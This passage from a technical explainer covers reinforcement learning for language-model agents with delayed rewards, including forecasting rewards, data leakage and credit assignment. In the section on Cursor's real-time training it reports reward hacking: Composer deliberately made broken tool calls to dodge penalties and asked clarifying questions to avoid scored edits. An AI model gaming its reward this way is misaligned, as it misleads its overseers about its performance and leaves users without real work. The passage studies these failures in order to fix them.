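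KLong trained with a different judge from PaperBench's official grader, o3-mini, so it did not train directly against the grader used for its final evaluation. The two judging setups ranked three other models in the same order, but the training setup gave higher scores, including 60.66 instead of 52.31 for GPT-5. A six-hour limit also cuts off many attempts at a task that took the model nearly nine hours on average before reinforcement learning, so the reward for those attempts is based on unfinished work.

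### Training across summaries

KLong's splitting fits long rollouts into training by dropping some of the earlier text. *Self-summarization* instead trains the agent to choose what to keep. Cassano and Rush describe Cursor's version in *Training Composer for longer horizons*. When the text reaches a set length, the system prompts the model to summarise its work so far. The model then continues from the summary and a short record of its plan and remaining tasks, and may repeat this many times. Training treats the whole chain as one rollout and gives every token the same final reward, including those in the summaries. This makes the model more likely to write summaries that help it succeed and less likely to write ones that lose important information.

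In tests on difficult software tasks with limits of 40,000 and 80,000 tokens, training the model to summarise its work halved the error caused by shortening the text, compared with using a carefully written summarising prompt. The trained model's summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, against more than 5,000 for the prompted ones. In one case, an early version of Composer 2 worked for 170 turns to get the video game Doom running on a simulated processor, and reduced over 100,000 tokens of work to 1,000.

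This means the context window no longer limits the length of a rollout, but the final reward still doesn't show which summary or action caused the outcome. If the accounts agent leaves a promised refund out of its noon summary and loses the customer, training discourages every summary and action from that day equally.

### How extra steps affect learning

Long tasks are often more complicated than short ones, which makes it hard to tell whether length itself is a problem. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, accepted at ICML, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks with the same rules and kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions they required. Length alone made training severely unstable. Agents rarely found a complete solution by chance, and when they did, it was hard to tell which actions had helped.

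This is partly because small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake 60% of the time, but a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. For a simplified model in which any mistake loses the reward, *h1* (2025) proves that training directly on long tasks requires batches that grow exponentially with the number of steps. Starting with short tasks and gradually lengthening them avoids that growth. In account management, one bad email won't lose a hundred customers, so the difficulty probably grows more slowly with the number of steps.

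Kim and colleagues got better results by shortening the task from the agent's point of view. They combined several steps into one higher-level action or divided the goal into subgoals, and tested these changes on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained this way also did better on longer versions of the tasks they had not trained on. In a follow-up on Sudoku, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) found that agents trained with GRPO took more and more unnecessary turns as training went on, which would make an already long rollout longer.

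### Lambert's doubts about very long episodes

In mid-2025 Nathan Lambert, who researches language-model training, questioned whether developers could extend reinforcement learning to tasks whose feedback arrives after hours or days. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he contrasted the 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer then common in training with proposals for 1 million to 100 million. He accepted that future algorithms might handle stale data and a single reward for millions of tokens. But he worried that sparser rewards would give training more room to change intermediate steps in undesirable ways that are hard to detect.

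He also compared the problem to robotics, where training a system end to end by reinforcement learning was not the leading method. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts, often in parallel simulations, and harder real-world tasks allow fewer attempts. Lambert suspected that agents such as OpenAI's Deep Research had learned individual skills through reinforcement learning, and that prompting and longer running times then let them combine those skills to complete long tasks.

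Results from 2026 partly answer this. QwenGyre improved a strong model with rollouts of around a million tokens, the bottom of Lambert's range, and KLong gained from reinforcement learning on attempts lasting hours. Both used software tasks, which developers can run in many copies and grade immediately. KLong gained more from imitation than from reinforcement learning, which fits Lambert's suggestion that developers should carefully choose the first examples a model learns from. His comparison with robotics still applies to the accounts agent, because developers can't rerun the same year with the same customers.

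As of late 2026, documented training rollouts for language-model agents last hours. KLong's six-hour limit is among the longest published, though companies may have privately trained on longer rollouts.

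## Storing a rollout and rewarding it when the outcome arrives

The accounts agent doesn't have to keep running until the contracts come up for renewal. Its work on 2 March ends that evening, and only the reward is missing. The developer can store the day's rollout, use the machines for something else, and fill in the reward a year later:

1. Save the rollout, including the probability that the policy gave to each token it wrote.
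2. Save whatever will identify the outcome later, such as the customer's contract number and renewal date.
3. When that date comes, look up what happened.
4. Compute the reward and attach it to the stored rollout.
5. Compute the advantages and update the current model.

The trainer needs the saved probabilities to correct for the age of the policy, and the developer may have deleted the old model by the time the outcome arrives. The saved probabilities are useful even without a delay, because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which describes a model for business software, corrects for this mismatch by weighting each token by the ratio of the two probabilities, up to a cap.

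### FutureWorld's daily cycle

FutureWorld, the forecasting system of Han and colleagues, runs this procedure every day. It collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84–85°F. After filtering, about 2,000 questions remain, and the system keeps 500 spread across different subjects. For each question, the agent searches the web at least once and gives a probability $p$ that the event will happen. The outcome $z$, which the system looks up the next evening, is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reward is

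$$r = -(p - z)^2$$

This is the negative of the *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting error. A forecast of 80% earns −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't. If the true chance is $q$, the expected reward for a forecast of $p$ is $-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$. This is highest at $p = q$, so the agent does best by forecasting the true chance. An answer without a valid probability earns −1, the lowest possible reward.

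Han and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose, the Brier score improved, and the models' probabilities came closer to how often events happened. All three models also got higher overall scores on a benchmark that mixes yes-or-no, multiple-choice and numerical questions, although a breakdown for one day shows that not every model improved on every type.

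These results show that a reward filled in a day late can train an agent. It is less clear how the agents improved, because they could read prediction markets, where people bet on many of the same events, and some of the gain may come from learning to look up the odds. The delay also did little harm. Each evening's questions go out at 20:00, half an hour before the previous evening's outcomes arrive, so on this schedule a batch is only one round of training old when the system uses it.

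FutureWorld could not find an outcome for 35.65% of questions on average, even though the events were due to resolve within a day, in some cases because websites published late. It discards these questions after one failed attempt to find the outcome. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this wastes rollouts whose outcomes might appear a few days later.

For the accounts agent, discarding unresolved cases could also bias the training. Customers can cancel at any time but can renew only when the contract ends. If the developer checked after six months and kept only the resolved cases, all of those cases would be cancellations. The developer could avoid this by waiting until each contract's renewal date before using any of its results.

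### Training on events that have already happened

In forecasting, a developer can avoid the wait by using past events, showing the model only what was known beforehand and scoring its forecast immediately. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on 5,120 questions, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The questions resolved days to weeks after those dates, but the researchers already had the answers. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had determined them from later news without access to the forecasts.

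They used the *log score* as the reward:

$$r = z \ln p + (1-z)\ln(1-p)$$

The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but it penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Turtel and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible reward was about −6.9, compared with −1 for the Brier score. Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, trained a model on about 10,000 past questions and found training steadier with the Brier score, possibly because that score has a narrower range.

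Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 293 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, all with later forecast dates than the training questions:

| Model | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.2472 | 0.2175 |
| Median of seven forecasts from that model | 0.2390 | 0.2289 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.2111 | 0.1905 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.1793 | 0.1042 |

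The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor, since answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Some of the gain may come from learning how often such questions resolve "yes". Mantic reports that only 18.8% of comparable questions in one earlier Metaculus tournament resolved "yes". On a test set with that proportion, answering 18.8% every time would score 0.153. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their model with a constant forecast, so their result does not show how much of the gain came from judging individual events better and how much from learning the average rate.

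### How answers leak into the past

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a common safeguard, a search engine's date filter, on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. With the filter set to return only pages from before each question opened, Google still returned at least one page that directly gave away the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did for 55%.

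Some pages had an old publication date but newer contents, such as a missile-tracking page first published in 2017 that listed launches through 2023. Others had an old article beside a sidebar linking to recent news, or gave the wrong date for their last update. Even missing information could be revealing, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

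On 93 questions with leaked answers, a model had a Brier score of 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given the pages with strong leaks. That difference is about twice the improvement that Turtel and colleagues got from training, although the models and questions were different. Leakage in a test makes a forecaster look better than it is, but it is probably worse in training, because it rewards the agent for finding pages that reveal the answer. That skill doesn't help it predict events that haven't happened yet.

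*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that a model may also recall an outcome instead of predicting it if the event occurred before its training data ended. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the choice of questions can give away results. For example, if a developer writes questions from later news reports, a question about whether an obscure politician will resign is more likely to be included if the politician did resign.

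Turtel and colleagues guarded against these problems by using only events after the model's knowledge cutoff and writing questions only from earlier articles. They selected articles by the publisher's date, which doesn't rule out later edits, but the untrained model's score of 0.2472 suggests that the answers were not easy to find in the articles. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) went further by searching a fixed collection of news articles and excluding those from the month before each question resolved.

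FutureWorld avoids leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet, at the price of waiting for them.

### One outcome per situation

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Dallas doesn't change the temperature, so one reading can be used to grade any number of forecasts, including ones a model makes a year later from old data. This suits GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose four attempts give probabilities of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%, and the event happens. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, and their advantages are about +1.1, +0.7, −0.2 and −1.5. Mantic notes that two forecasts in a group almost never get the same reward, so a group of eight was enough.

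The accounts agent affects the outcome its developer measures. If it offers a customer a discount and the customer renews, the developer can't tell whether the customer would have renewed without one. Old records don't help as they do in forecasting, because they contain only the results of what the company actually did. With one attempt per situation, the group's average is that attempt's reward $R$, so the advantage is $R - R = 0$ and the model learns nothing. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes the same failure in larger groups when every attempt earns the same reward.

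A developer can instead compare different customers, as FlashREINFORCE does with its batch average, but this adds noise. Suppose a phone call raises a customer's chance of renewing from 80% to 83%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the developer would need about 1,300 customers who received the call and another 1,300 who didn't. Choosing at random whom to call would prevent systematic bias, such as the bias that would come from calling only the angriest customers, but it would not reduce the number of customers needed.

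A simulator can provide the missing comparison. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent runs for 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant cuts its orders weeks later. The simulator can restart from any morning with the same history and the same random events, so that only the agent's decisions differ.

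They used this to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each group consisted of four copies of the agent that started from the same morning, between day 60 and day 85, and continued to day 89. A copy earned a reward of 1 if it made more profit than an earlier recorded run from that morning. Even with this setup, only 8 of the 16 groups contained both successes and failures, and the other 8 had no effect on the model.

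After four updates, the agent cancelled its arrangements for covering customers' shortfalls 1.0 times per quarter instead of 5.8 on a business it had not trained on. Profit rose by $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the true gain could be zero, and the agent still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter. The simulator made the comparison fair, but it fixed how customers react to a missed delivery. An agent trained in it would learn those reactions even if real customers react differently.

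### Cursor's five-hour loop

Developers of deployed agents often have no simulator and can't repeat an attempt. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that they usually can't access their users' environments and users rarely give a numerical score. The user's next message may still show what went wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to train on that message by comparing the model's response with what the same model would have written if it had already seen the message. This method needs only one attempt, but a customer's next email won't show whether they will renew next year.

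Cursor uses signals from real users to train Composer, its programming model. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from people using it, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The user signals include whether someone kept an edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message, according to an online course from Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates the system to March 2026.

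Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. With the improved version, edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not give sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also closely match what the model was rewarded for, so they would probably improve even if it had partly learned to raise its scores without becoming more useful. Still, the results are evidence from real users that training on delayed reactions can improve a model already in wide use.

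Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor at first discarded examples with broken calls. Discarding an example doesn't directly make its behaviour more likely, but punishing other failures makes them less likely, and broken calls can take their place. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

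In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it would not be penalized for code it hadn't written. Some of these questions were presumably useful, which made the problem harder to spot. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

In both cases, the model could influence whether its work received a score. FutureWorld can discard unresolved questions more safely because a forecast doesn't affect whether a website publishes the answer. If a developer training an accounts agent excluded customers transferred to human staff from scoring, the agent might learn to transfer everyone who seemed likely to leave.

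Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, and that each one works like a bug report. That depends on feedback arriving quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but if the accounts agent found a trick that harmed renewals, it could use the trick on every customer for a year before the first results came in.

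### How long a developer can wait

The short cycle lets Cursor train on data from the current version of the model, or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that their signal is already noisy and needs large batches, and that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. A rollout becomes just as stale in storage as it does while running, so the limit of about eight updates a year for year-long rollouts also applies to rollouts stored for a year.

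Slower updates don't solve the attribution problem. By the time a customer renews, the agent may have dealt with them on dozens of other days, and each day's work probably made only a small difference. If the phone call raised the chance of renewal by 0.3 percentage points instead of 3, the developer would need about 140,000 customers in each group instead of 1,300, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

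Conditions also change. A discount that kept customers last year may be pointless after a competitor cuts its prices. The importance ratio corrects for changes in the policy but not for changes in the customers or the market.

The wait has no fixed limit, since a developer with many similar customers, slow updates and a stable market can wait longer. Cursor's feedback usually takes an hour and FutureWorld's takes a day. Jackson and colleagues are adapting their system to tasks where users return only every few hours, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work. Waits of a few weeks seem feasible for a company with thousands of similar accounts. After a year, the renewals are probably more useful for checking a forecaster than for updating the agent directly, and the forecaster's predictions can reward the agent sooner.

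## Assigning credit once the outcome is known

A renewal provides a single reward for what may be thousands of actions, and GRPO would credit them all equally. Once the outcome is known, a developer can assign credit less evenly. Hindsight relabeling changes the goal an attempt is judged against. Return decomposition divides the reward among steps, and hindsight credit assignment compares each action's probability given the outcome with its probability before the outcome was known. All three methods need a real outcome, so they don't shorten the wait for it.

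### Hindsight relabeling

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, worked with agents that receive a goal as part of their input, such as a robot arm told to push a block to a certain spot. The reward is −1 at every step where the block is somewhere else, and 0 when it is in the right place. A 50-step attempt that never gets there has a return of −50, whether the arm nearly succeeded or never touched the block. Their method gets some use out of such failures:

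1. Record the attempt at the original goal.
2. Find a goal that the attempt did reach, such as the spot where the block ended up.
3. Recompute the rewards as if that had been the goal all along.
4. Train on both versions.

Early in training, even random movements reach the substitute goals. The goals get harder as the policy improves, so the agent gets a curriculum without anyone having to design it. The method needs an algorithm that can learn from data collected under another policy, because the arm chose its actions while aiming for a different spot.

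A language agent's goal is in its prompt, so relabeling means writing a new prompt for an old attempt. If an agent asked for a company's 2025 revenue finds only the 2024 figure, the record is a good demonstration of how to find the 2024 figure. *AgentHER* (2026) turns failed attempts into training examples this way. It accepts a new goal only if the observations in the record support every factual claim the goal implies and two separate judge models are both confident that the attempt achieves it. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) reports that relabeling raised success rates on all its benchmarks, but it used the relabeled attempts to build a knowledge base for the agent, so the result is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

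Relabeling makes sense when users want many different things from an agent and the record shows which of them it achieved. The accounts agent has one main goal. If a customer leaves, relabeling the attempt as a success at losing the customer isn't useful, because users don't want that outcome. The developer could instead relabel the attempt with the goal "close the complaint within ten minutes", but this would teach the agent to close complaints quickly, which may be why the customer left.

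An agent can also get credit for luck. Suppose a customer buys a three-year contract because their company has just merged with a larger one. Training the agent on the record as a demonstration of how to sell such contracts would teach it to repeat whatever it happened to be doing at the time.

### Return decomposition

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) keeps the goal unchanged and divides the reward among the steps of an attempt. It trains a model on completed attempts to predict the final return from everything up to a given step. Each step then receives the change in that prediction as its reward.

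Suppose a renewal is worth 1 and a cancellation 0, and customers like this one renew 70% of the time. The agent takes five steps:

| Step | Prediction afterwards | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the customer's history | 0.70 | 0 |
| 2. Sends a form reply to a complaint | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 3. Asks a human to phone | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 4. Offers a small discount | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 5. Explains when a missing feature will arrive | 0.85 | +0.05 |
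| Customer renews (final correction) | 1.00 | +0.15 |

The five payments add up to 0.15, and the correction brings the total to 0.30. This is the return of 1 minus the starting prediction of 0.70. If the customer had cancelled, the correction would have been −0.85 and the total −0.70, again the return minus 0.70. The intermediate predictions cancel, as they do in GAE. Writing $g_t$ for the prediction after step $t$ and $R$ for the return:

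$$\sum_{t=1}^{5}(g_t - g_{t-1}) + (R - g_5) = R - g_0$$

RUDDER includes the starting prediction in the first reward, so the rewards add up to exactly the return. Leaving it out lowers the total by a constant that the agent's actions can't change.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the best policy under the new rewards is also the best under the original ones. This holds even if the predictor is poor, provided that there is no discounting, the final correction is included, and training maximises the sum of the new rewards. But the guarantee is less useful to a developer than it seems, because training on such sums amounts to subtracting a baseline from the final result, which leaves all the luck in that result. For example, the new rewards from step 3 onward add up to 0.40, which is the return of 1 minus the 0.60 predicted just before that step.

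The large efficiency gains come from judging each step by its own reward and ignoring later rewards. This is safe only if the later rewards are expected to sum to zero, which requires each reward to equal, on average, the true change in expected return. If the predictor wrongly treated discounts as helpful, it would reward every step that offered one, and the correction at the end would not affect those steps because later rewards are ignored. Bad news that arrives between two steps, such as an angry message, is less of a problem. The next reward includes the resulting drop in expected return whatever the agent does, so the drop doesn't favour one action over another.

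The predictor can also be accurate while relying on events that didn't cause the outcome. Suppose customers who receive a helpful call usually send a thank-you note that evening. The predictor could learn to predict renewals from the note, and the call would get no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". They reduce it by giving the predictor the differences between consecutive steps, so that later inputs don't repeat what earlier ones showed.

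In small artificial tasks, RUDDER learned faster than the standard methods, and its lead over some of them grew exponentially with the delay. On 52 Atari video games its gain over PPO was modest, with RUDDER reaching the higher final score in 29 games and PPO in 23. It did much better on four games the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where the score arrives only at the end. RUDDER's predictor worked on chunks of 500 frames, and the researchers warn that it has trouble with very long sequences and can produce spurious rewards.

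Later methods split the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several, including one that fits a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the return, and one that gives each step an equal share, much as GRPO does.

### Hindsight credit assignment

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from a different question: given how things turned out, how likely is it that the agent took this action? If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the policy's probability for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $h(a \mid s, z)$ is the probability that it took that action given the later outcome $z$, then Bayes' rule gives

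$$\frac{h(a \mid s, z)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(z \mid s, a)}{P(z \mid s)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference.

Suppose an agent handles 100 customers in the same situation. It arranges calls to 20, and 18 of those renew. Of the 80 customers not called, 62 renew. The policy arranges a call with 20% probability, but 18 of the 80 customers who renewed, or 22.5%, had a call. The ratio of these percentages is 22.5/20 = 1.125, which equals the 90% renewal rate after a call divided by the overall renewal rate of 80%.

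When the outcome is the return $Z$, the advantage is the average, over attempts that took the action, of

$$\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, Z)}\right) Z$$

This is 1 − 0.2/0.225, or 0.111, for a called customer who renews and zero for one who leaves. Since 90% of called customers renew, the average is 0.10, which equals the call's true advantage of 90% minus 80%.

With counts like these, subtraction would have given the same answer. The method is meant for situations that rarely recur. A model then learns $h$ by predicting the agent's action from the situation and its outcome, which is ordinary supervised learning. If the outcome doesn't improve the prediction, the action gets no credit, so luck unrelated to the action drops out of the estimate.

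Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this only on tiny tasks. In one, the first choice determined the final reward, and random rewards arrived in between. The version that conditioned on later situations performed best under this noise. The version that conditioned on the total return did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to learn the distribution of the noise first. Harutyunyan and colleagues left larger problems to future work. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still listed learning $h$ from limited data as an open question.

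### Versions for language agents

In 2026, three groups adapted these ideas to language agents, mostly using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their benchmarks include ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), WebShop (a simulated online store), and sets of questions that the agent answers by searching.

In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the agent itself to estimate $h$ instead of training a separate model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful end state to the agent's prompt and measures the probability the agent then assigns to its past actions. It adds the resulting credit to the usual GRPO advantage. Scoring existing text takes little compute, and this step took about 8.3% of training time.

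HCAPO divides each action's hindsight score by the average score in the same attempt, whereas the formula divides the action's hindsight probability by its original probability. This difference can reverse the ranking of actions. In a simplified example where each action is a single token, a routine lookup has a probability of 99% both before and after the model sees the outcome, while a decisive phone call goes from 20% to 40%. The formula gives ratios of 1 for the lookup and 2 for the call. HCAPO takes the fifth root of each hindsight probability, which gives scores of 0.998 and 0.83. If the attempt's average score is 0.95, HCAPO's ratios are 1.05 for the lookup and 0.88 for the call. HCAPO limits the effect by keeping all ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 and by cancelling negative hindsight credit in successful attempts, but the lookup may still get a bonus that the call doesn't.

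*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gets the ratio by counting. It assumes that an action always has the same result in the same situation, and that the chance of success depends only on the current situation. Under these assumptions, the ratio is the chance of success after the step divided by the chance before it. If opening the right cupboard raises the chance from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5. The credit is the logarithm of this ratio, which is RUDDER's change in prediction on a logarithmic scale. To estimate the chances, GraphHCA runs eight attempts at a task, merges identical situations into one graph, and works backward from the successes and failures. These calculations took 0.062% of the running time.

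In *From Outcomes to Actions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) present hindsight policy optimization (HPO), which gives more credit to steps that resemble those in successful attempts. HPO measures this resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each situation and action into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers. Evidence about one search can therefore inform the credit given to a differently worded search for the same fact. Jiang and colleagues show that this reduces noise but adds some bias.

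The table gives success rates or average scores in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models, with GRPO first and the hindsight method second.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search questions | TextCraft (a crafting game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 77.6 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 73.8 | No GRPO result | Not tested |
| GraphHCA | 73.4 → 96.9 | 75.4 → 82.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| HPO | Not tested | Not tested | 39.5 → 44.1 | 87 → 93 |

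The WebShop results need careful interpretation because differences in setup can evidently matter as much as the method. GRPO scored 75.4% in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, higher than the 73.8% Tan and colleagues report for HCAPO with the same base model. Tan and colleagues also took their GRPO results from an earlier paper.

Much of the improvement may come from giving different steps different credit, whether or not the method uses hindsight. In Tan and colleagues' comparison on ALFWorld, GiGPO, which compares attempts that passed through the same situation, scored 90.8%, just below HCAPO's 91.4%. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GraphGPO, which scores steps by the shortest path to success, scored 94.1% against GraphHCA's 96.9%.

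### Credit for actions that did not cause success

A model can produce a plausible but wrong explanation of a past success. If the accounts agent predicts that discounts keep customers, it will assign a higher probability to an earlier discount once it is told that the customer renewed. HCAPO would then give the discount extra credit, even if this company's discounts mostly lead customers to ask for more. This problem matters less in a household simulation, because a language model can already predict that cleaning a plate involves a sink.

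Tan and colleagues found a related error in ALFWorld. Their model easily identified the final cleaning action as useful, but it sometimes gave low scores to necessary early steps, such as walking to a place or opening a container. They fixed this by averaging each step's credit with the next step's, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%, level with GraphHCA. The averaging moves credit back by only one step, so it would be far from enough for a promise made in March that leads to success the following February.

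They also report that HCAPO reduced "redundant" actions, but they count an action as redundant if its hindsight score is low. The decline shows that the agent's actions came to agree more with the scores, which doesn't establish that the scores were right. The WebShop results are better evidence, because attempts shortened to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 with GRPO, while success rose. In a separate test on ALFWorld, a smaller model's success rate rose from 72.8% to 87.0% as the researchers increased the weight on hindsight credit. The scores must therefore contain useful information, even if some are wrong.

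Jiang and colleagues examined the credit HPO gave to individual steps. In one failed attempt, the agent had to name the museum that holds a carved casket. Its search returned the right museum, but the agent chose another from the results. HPO gave the search +1.20 and the answer −0.57. In a successful attempt, the agent first gave the right answer in the wrong format and then corrected it. HPO gave these two steps −0.47 and +0.38, while GRPO gave both +1.29. HPO's values are sensible in these cases, but a few examples can't show how often it rewards a step merely because the step resembles what successful agents do.

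Counting real outcomes can mislead as well, if it combines situations that differ. Suppose the agent has 100 angry and 100 calm customers, and mostly arranges calls for the angry ones:

| Customers | Renewed after a call | Renewed without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Calm | 9 of 10 (90%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| All | 57 of 90 (63%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

A call raises the renewal rate by 10 points among both angry and calm customers, but appears to lower it by 11 points when the two groups are combined. The hindsight ratio for calls is above 1 within each group but 0.91 overall, so training on the combined record would discourage calls. Harutyunyan and colleagues' formula avoids this error as long as $s$ includes everything that influenced the agent's choice. The error returns if $s$ is a summary that omits the customer's mood or an embedding that places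 angry and calm customers close together.

The direct way to test the credit assigned to a step is to return to the same moment, change that one action and see what happens. A developer can do this in ALFWorld or in the simulated wholesaler of Bansal and colleagues. Tan, Zhu, Jiang and their colleagues judge their methods mainly by benchmark scores, and none of them reports systematically checking step credits this way. With real customers, the nearest equivalent is to arrange some calls at random and compare their measured effect with the credit the method assigns.

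### What would have to hold for outcomes months away

All of these language-agent benchmarks score an attempt as soon as it ends. ALFWorld allows at most 50 steps per attempt, TextCraft 30 and WebShop 15, and the search tasks allow four turns. The results show that hindsight credit helps when the reward comes at the end of a short attempt, but not whether it helps when the outcome arrives months after the rollout.

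Assigning credit for a late outcome would require a record of what happened between the episode and the outcome. If a human colleague rescued a customer's account in October and the log stops in March, any method will credit the wrong work. The agent must also have acted differently in similar situations. An action it always takes has a probability of 1 both before and after the outcome is known, so the ratio of the two is 1 however useful the action is. GraphHCA requires situations to repeat exactly, and it gives no step credit in a situation that only one attempt reached. With real customers, that would be nearly every situation, leaving GraphHCA with GRPO's single advantage for the whole attempt.

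Dividing the reward doesn't make small effects easier to detect. If a call raises renewals from 80% to 83% and the agent arranges one for half its customers, 50.9% of those who renew will have had a call. A hindsight model would have to distinguish 50.9% from 50%, and an error of one percentage point could make the call's credit negative.

A developer with enough past renewals might fit a credit model to them and apply it to new work. Jiang and colleagues tried something similar. They removed the outcome reward and trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on how closely its attempts resembled stored successes. It did only slightly worse than the model trained with outcome rewards. They suggest this method for tasks where checking the outcome is expensive, and it could equally apply where the outcome arrives late. The agent could then learn from its work the same day, but its reward would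 be an estimate based on past customers.

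## Learned value functions that stand in for the rest of a task

A critic gives the developer a more general way to train the agent on a day's work that same day. The developer stops recording at the end of the day, uses the critic to predict the return still to come, and trains on that prediction in place of the missing rewards. Researchers call this substitution *bootstrapping*. Whether it helps depends on where the critic's predictions came from.

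### How a critic learns to predict

The simplest method fits the critic to returns that the developer has already observed. For every situation $s_t$ in a set of finished rollouts, training reduces the squared error

$$\sum_t \bigl(V(s_t) - G_t\bigr)^2$$

A critic trained to minimize squared error learns to predict the average outcome. If a renewal counts as 1 and a non-renewal as 0, and 80 of 100 customers in the same situation renewed, the critic learns to predict 0.8, which estimates the probability of success under the policy that produced the rollouts. This method, called Monte Carlo fitting, can't use a situation for training until that situation's outcome is known.

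*Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) trains each prediction toward the next one. Its target is the reward that has just arrived plus the critic's prediction from the new situation:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the one-step error $\delta_t$ from which GAE builds its advantages, and $\alpha$ is a small learning rate. Suppose the critic predicts a 70% chance that a customer will renew. A week later the customer has started using a new feature, and the critic predicts 90%. With $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and no reward in between, the update moves the first prediction to 72%. The update doesn't require knowing whether this customer renewed, but the critic must have learned the 90% from earlier customers who used the feature and whose contracts had already come up for renewal.

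TD learning can also make better use of limited data. Suppose only five customers have attended a new training session, and all five then adopted the feature. Monte Carlo fitting has to wait a year for their renewal outcomes, and then has only five to average. TD learning can use the records of everyone who has ever adopted the feature. Its estimate will be too high if customers who adopt the feature after a session are less committed than those who found it themselves, and the critic can't tell the two groups apart.

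Most critics for language models avoid this risk by learning only from final outcomes. Venkatraman and colleagues train theirs this way, as does *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

### A rollout cut before the outcome

Suppose a renewal is worth $1,000. When a customer complains one afternoon, the critic correctly predicts a return of $780 from that point. The agent gives the customer a $20 credit, the customer replies cheerfully, and at close of business the critic predicts $830. But customers who get credits renew only 77% of the time, because many of them come to expect more.

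| | Stop on 2 March and use the critic | Wait for the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the day | −$20 | −$20 |
| Rest of the return | $830, predicted | $1,000 or $0, averaging $770 |
| Return | $810 | $980 or −$20, averaging $750 |
| Prediction before the credit | $780 | $780 |
| Advantage of giving the credit | +$30 | +$200 or −$800, averaging −$30 |

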